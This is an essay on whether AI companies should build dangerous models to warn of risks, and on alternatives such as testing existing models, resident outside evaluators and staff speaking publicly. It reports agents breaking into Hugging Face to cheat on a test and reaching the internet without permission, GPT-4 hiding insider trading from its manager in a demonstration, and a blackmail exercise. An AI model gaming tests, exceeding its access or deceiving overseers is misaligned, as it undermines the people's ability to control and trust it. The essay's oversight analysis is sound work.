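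The policy change may have lowered the chance that Anthropic's warnings work. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have moved others to act, whereas a report of an unacceptable risk will not get the same reaction if it includes a justification for going ahead. Karnofsky expects that pausing before the evidence was compelling would mostly look like crying wolf. He does not rule out that pausing to sound the alarm could one day be Anthropic's best option, but he thinks that would depend on the evidence and politics at the time.

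### If rivals would have built it, they would have shown it

If a competitor would soon have built a similar system, it would probably soon have supplied similar evidence too. The calculation so far leaves this out by assuming that only the developer could give the warning. Defenders who discount the harm because of the competitor must also discount the benefit.

The q in the formula should therefore be the amount by which the developer *raises* the chance of protection. Suppose Anthropic's warning has a 50% chance of working, and a warning from a competitor's system three months later would have had a 40% chance. Anthropic raises the chance by ten percentage points, which reduces risk by 10% × 2 = 0.2 points. The three-month speed-up adds 0.4 points, so the project does more harm than good even though its warning is more likely to work.

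If nobody else was close to building the system, the developer can claim nearly all of the benefit, but it also has to accept responsibility for speeding up development a lot. If others would have built it anyway, that alone doesn't show that building it first was worthwhile. The developer has to show that its warning was usefully earlier or franker than the one the world would otherwise have received.

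How much an earlier warning is worth depends on how soon the danger is due. Suppose both warnings were certain to work, and the 10% risk is spread evenly over the next ten years. Three extra months of protection then cover a fortieth of the risk and remove a fifth of that:

10% × 3/120 × 20% = 0.05 percentage points

That is far less than the 0.4 points that the speed-up adds. If all the risk fell within the next year, starting three months sooner would remove 0.5 points and just about justify the project. So the earlier start is worth little unless the danger is close.

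This fits what happened in 2026. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, proving again, without anyone intending it, that AI could hack. Attackers could soon have used similar abilities, and software companies put the three months to good use. Mozilla, for example, had already fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Governments did much less, and by July the Mythos demonstration had led to no binding rules for developers. The head start seems to have achieved little against the larger dangers Amodei has in mind, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

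Anthropic's frankness should be compared with that of the developer that would actually have come next. This was probably OpenAI, its nearest competitor, rather than a criminal group or a military laboratory, which would have kept quiet and used the flaws. OpenAI had written about the dangers of its own models since GPT-2, and it quickly admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack was already public. The world would probably still have heard about the danger. But Anthropic organised its demonstration and brought in the people who could repair the software, whereas OpenAI's demonstration was an accident that harmed another company. Without Mythos Preview, that accident might have been the first clear proof of the danger, and defenders would have begun their repairs only afterwards.

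A leading developer can also set an example, and it deserves just as much credit for this even if a competitor would have supplied the same evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it, and say that such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company without a frontier model would have found it harder to set this example. But Williams and Freund also worry that the same companies will use Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without publishing the risk reports and safety plans that Anthropic offered in exchange.

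## Ways to warn without advancing the technology

Much of the risk in building AI to warn of its dangers comes from training a stronger model. A developer can skip that step if existing models already show the dangers or if someone else can supply the evidence.

### Tests of existing models

Researchers can look for dangerous behaviour in a model already on sale, as Anthropic did in its blackmail exercise. Testing costs far less than training and gives competitors no new system to copy. Outsiders can often repeat the test, which helps persuade technical experts, regulators and companies deciding whether to use the model. But a test can't reveal an ability that existing models lack, and some results are ambiguous, like those of Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge.

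Competitors also learn from published results what models can do. Paul Christiano, who had helped start the testing group ARC Evals (now METR), argued in 2023 that sharing this information makes AI safer even if it attracts investment. He wanted researchers to publish the tasks they set, how particular agents performed, and what those agents did well and badly. He would also include details of an agent's design that slightly improved on the best existing designs, if the results were hard to explain without them.

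Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company decides how well to guard a model partly by asking what a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer may trust a test because it wrongly believes the model can't tell the test from real use. Christiano also thought that, unless there was a dramatic accident, governments would respond largely to information about what AI could do, and that clear information would make reckless policies harder to defend.

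He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He expected that harm to be modest because the people keenest to build AI were already spending so heavily that more enthusiasm would add little. They also knew the models well, so published results would mostly inform everybody else.

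Christiano also thought that faster progress now could mean slower progress later, because developers would use up the easy improvements sooner. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, half a day would come back later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He valued a day of safety work at about twice as much once AI is very powerful, since researchers could then study systems closer to the ones they fear. Measured in today's days, the gain and the loss cancel out:

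0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

If 0.9 days came back, the world would gain the equivalent of 0.8 days, and if nothing came back it would lose a day. Christiano was therefore unsure whether speeding up agents was good or bad on balance. He leaned towards good, but strongly discouraged anyone from doing it deliberately to improve safety. So his argument supports publishing tests of existing models, but gives little support to training a stronger model to show what it can do.

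### Objections to Christiano

Critics mostly attacked a further claim, that agents are an unusually safe form of AI. Christiano reasoned that people can more easily supervise an agent that works in small steps they understand than one large model that does everything internally. One critic expected developers to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks instead, which would make their reasoning harder to follow.

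The critic's doubts look better founded after July 2026. Christiano had thought agents might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their objectives, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test after training had reinforced their habit of getting around limits. Investigators did learn a lot from the agents' written reasoning, so Christiano was partly right about supervision. The critic agreed with him that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall.

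Another commenter worried that companies would compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous abilities, to prove they had the best model. He suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

A third reply was that whether a test adds danger depends on what users would have done without it. If users are about to try something dangerous with a model, it is better to test it first under controlled conditions. If the tester builds a better system than users would have tried, or builds it much sooner, the test may create the danger it was meant to reveal. Nobody knows exactly what users will try, but a tester can reduce this risk by using models and tools that are already available.

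### Demonstrators outside the companies

An outside group can test a model without having a product to sell. It still needs expert staff and money, though much less money than a developer needs. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its May funding round. The money will pay for risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents, among other work.

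Outside groups also depend on companies for access. METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its launch, but said that to judge the model reliably it would need to test the final version and do its own further training on the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing. One METR staff member thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information held evaluation back more than any shortage of capacity or expertise at METR.

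Small demonstrations need less access. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo Research showed GPT-4, playing a stock trader in a simulation, acting on an illegal inside tip and then hiding this from its manager. Officials can understand such a demonstration without technical training. But it has the same weakness as the blackmail exercise, because a sceptic can say that the researchers contrived the scenario.

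Chemists have given a more concrete warning with modest resources. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. Its software designed possible drugs and gave lower scores to those it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers made the software reward toxicity instead and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

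The researchers made none of the molecules. They limited the data hazard by not publishing the new designs, but they couldn't avoid the idea hazard, because anyone who read about the work could understand the essential trick, which was to reverse a rule. Their result also had limits, since predicted toxicity may be wrong and an attacker would still have to make the substance and deliver it. Even so, a specialist could see from the work that ordinary drug-discovery software needed safeguards, and nobody had to train a frontier model to show this.

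### Does finding frontier dangers take a frontier developer?

The UK AI Security Institute used its access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview to observe the model completing the institute's simulated attacks, and did not have to train a model of its own. Defenders of building can object that no small demonstration would have revealed what Mythos Preview could do, and they are right that somebody had to train a model that strong before anyone could observe this.

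Outside evaluators sometimes need more than access to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that tests of the final version could not have caught it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to alerts. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work and so has an interest in the proposal, but OpenAI's timeline supports its argument because the agents were already reaching the internet without permission in May.

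So a developer has the most access to the evidence, but others may make better use of it. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert, and METR's investigators later worked out much of what had gone wrong. The investigators relied on records that only OpenAI had, but they did not need a frontier model of their own.

Anthropic's prediction that others would soon match Mythos Preview also weakens this objection. If rivals are going to build such systems anyway, someone who wants to warn the world can wait and test theirs. This fails if the rival refuses access or if its model does serious harm before outsiders can test it. Both problems are reasons to give outside testers a legal right of access, and neither requires the people giving the warning to build the model first.

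### Telling governments in private

A developer or evaluator can also show a danger to officials without announcing it. This keeps attackers from learning useful details and gives rivals less reason to hurry. It also fits the advice of OpenAI's forecasters, who recommended quieter publicity before GPT-4. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's abilities with US officials, but it also announced the model publicly.

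Private disclosure can convince only the people who receive it. If they decide to do nothing, voters and legislators don't know there was a danger to act on. If they decide that their country must win the AI race, nobody outside the group can argue with them. Outside scientists can't check the evidence either.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe, because only a few insiders could check whether the system was under control, and unethical, because a small group could gain enormous power without outsiders knowing. He had once feared that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but came to think they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about a secret project, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not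 from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their most important internal measurements and to let employees talk about how they were using unreleased models. He also proposed giving at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to those models for safety work.

One critic replied that American companies are probably worse at spying on each other than the Soviets were at spying on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn a lot from this much openness. It would point them to promising research and help them raise money, and they could train their own models on the answers of any models they could access. Another commenter thought investors and people in the industry mostly knew what was going on already, while the public could dismiss it as hype until credible sources confirmed it.

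The two replies concern different kinds of information. A company can reveal that its model is breaking out of tests without revealing how it trained the model. Rivals gain little from that fact alone if they have seen the same behavior in their own models, while legislators may be hearing of it for the first time. Secrecy is easiest to justify when it covers details an attacker could use and lasts only until someone fixes the flaw.

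### Staff who speak in public

People who work at AI companies can warn the public without releasing a model or even a test result. Bagiński and Buteau propose that employees who fear extinction, and would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, say so openly. An employee could keep working at the company while saying everyone should stop. Bagiński and Buteau also want influential staff to press their employers for a promise not to retaliate against those who speak, and to say publicly if the employer refuses. They argue that silence keeps people from learning how widely others share their fears, and makes it easier for those who joined a company for other reasons to hide them.

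Employees at three leading companies replied to *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, as the proposal is called:

- An OpenAI employee opposed a ban because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up for a sudden jump later. He put the chance that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades at "tiny", but supported a ban in advance on dangerous forms of it.
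- An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable called the world's approach "incredibly reckless". He was about 70% confident that stopping all such work for a few decades would be better than carrying on, and said he would probably quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt as he did.
- A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought that a ban had little political chance. He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and cost him influence, and preferred to make the case in internal memos.

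The DeepMind researcher also said that an employee who kept calling for a halt on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, and could be dismissed for giving them anyway. Another commenter replied that policymakers don't know whether to believe in the danger, and that several elected officials had noticed that the companies never asked anyone to stop them. If companies allow only cheerful interviews, the public will think that safety researchers are more confident than they are.

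Speaking out does almost nothing to speed up AI, but it can end the speaker's career. That risk makes a warning fairly good evidence of sincerity, particularly when the speaker has unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon's resignation showed. But the warning is still an opinion, and a sceptical official can find other employees who hold the opposite one.

A whole company could send a stronger signal by closing. But according to a reply to *A frontier AI company should shut down*, most people would take the closure for a business failure with an elaborate excuse unless the company were OpenAI or Anthropic. Closing would therefore be most convincing from the companies with the most to lose by it.

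### The pacing letter

The DeepMind researcher had said he would be shocked if even 50 lab employees called for a shutdown. In July 2026, staff at the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatures when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signers asked for the means to slow down, not a ban, so their number doesn't prove the researcher wrong. It does show that many more employees will speak out when the request is milder and they can make it together.

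The signatories acknowledged that competition kept any company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. That help made the letter safer for OpenAI's employees to sign, and so weaker as evidence of dissent. The letter was most useful for showing policymakers that people at more than one company wanted to slow down.

### Amodei's plan, and what came of it

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order. Each frontier company would give a resident team of outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even one or two extra years spent making models safe could greatly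 reduce the risk.

The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because no company will slow down on a rival's word alone. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Resident evaluators could check whether a company was following its stated practices at "the level of nuts and bolts", as he put it (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

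Anthropic carried out its part of the first step within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR was starting work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that if METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

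Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic has three levels of access, with only METR at the top. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would adopt employee-like access too. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose tasks appear in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

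| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults |

These are trials with limited terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, with rules about what they may see. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the scheme falls short of Altman's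 pledge. OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

Even full access gives an evaluator no power to stop anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, for three reasons: it has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed such ties and said that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Amodei had compared resident evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

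Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the right to publish without approval answers part of the complaint. An evaluator who can publish can embarrass a company, and if Anthropic threw METR out, that would itself be a warning. But publicity changes a company's behavior only if customers, investors or legislators care about it. The arrangement also creates a security risk, because every outside group with deep access is another place secrets could leak from, and METR now works inside two competing companies. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

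The other two steps had advanced much less by the start of December. Amodei was still outlining a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve AI. The United States had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either builds.

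Meanwhile Anthropic kept expanding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list that includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy internal spending to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, including the delay of Mythos and the company's support for export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

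Amodei's best argument for continuing to lead is that a leader's good practices spread. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's lead draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as into copying its safety practices. Amodei concedes that the method still has some effect, though a weaker one, when a company is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could let its rivals go first and keep part of that influence, along with its resident evaluators and its freedom to publish what they find.
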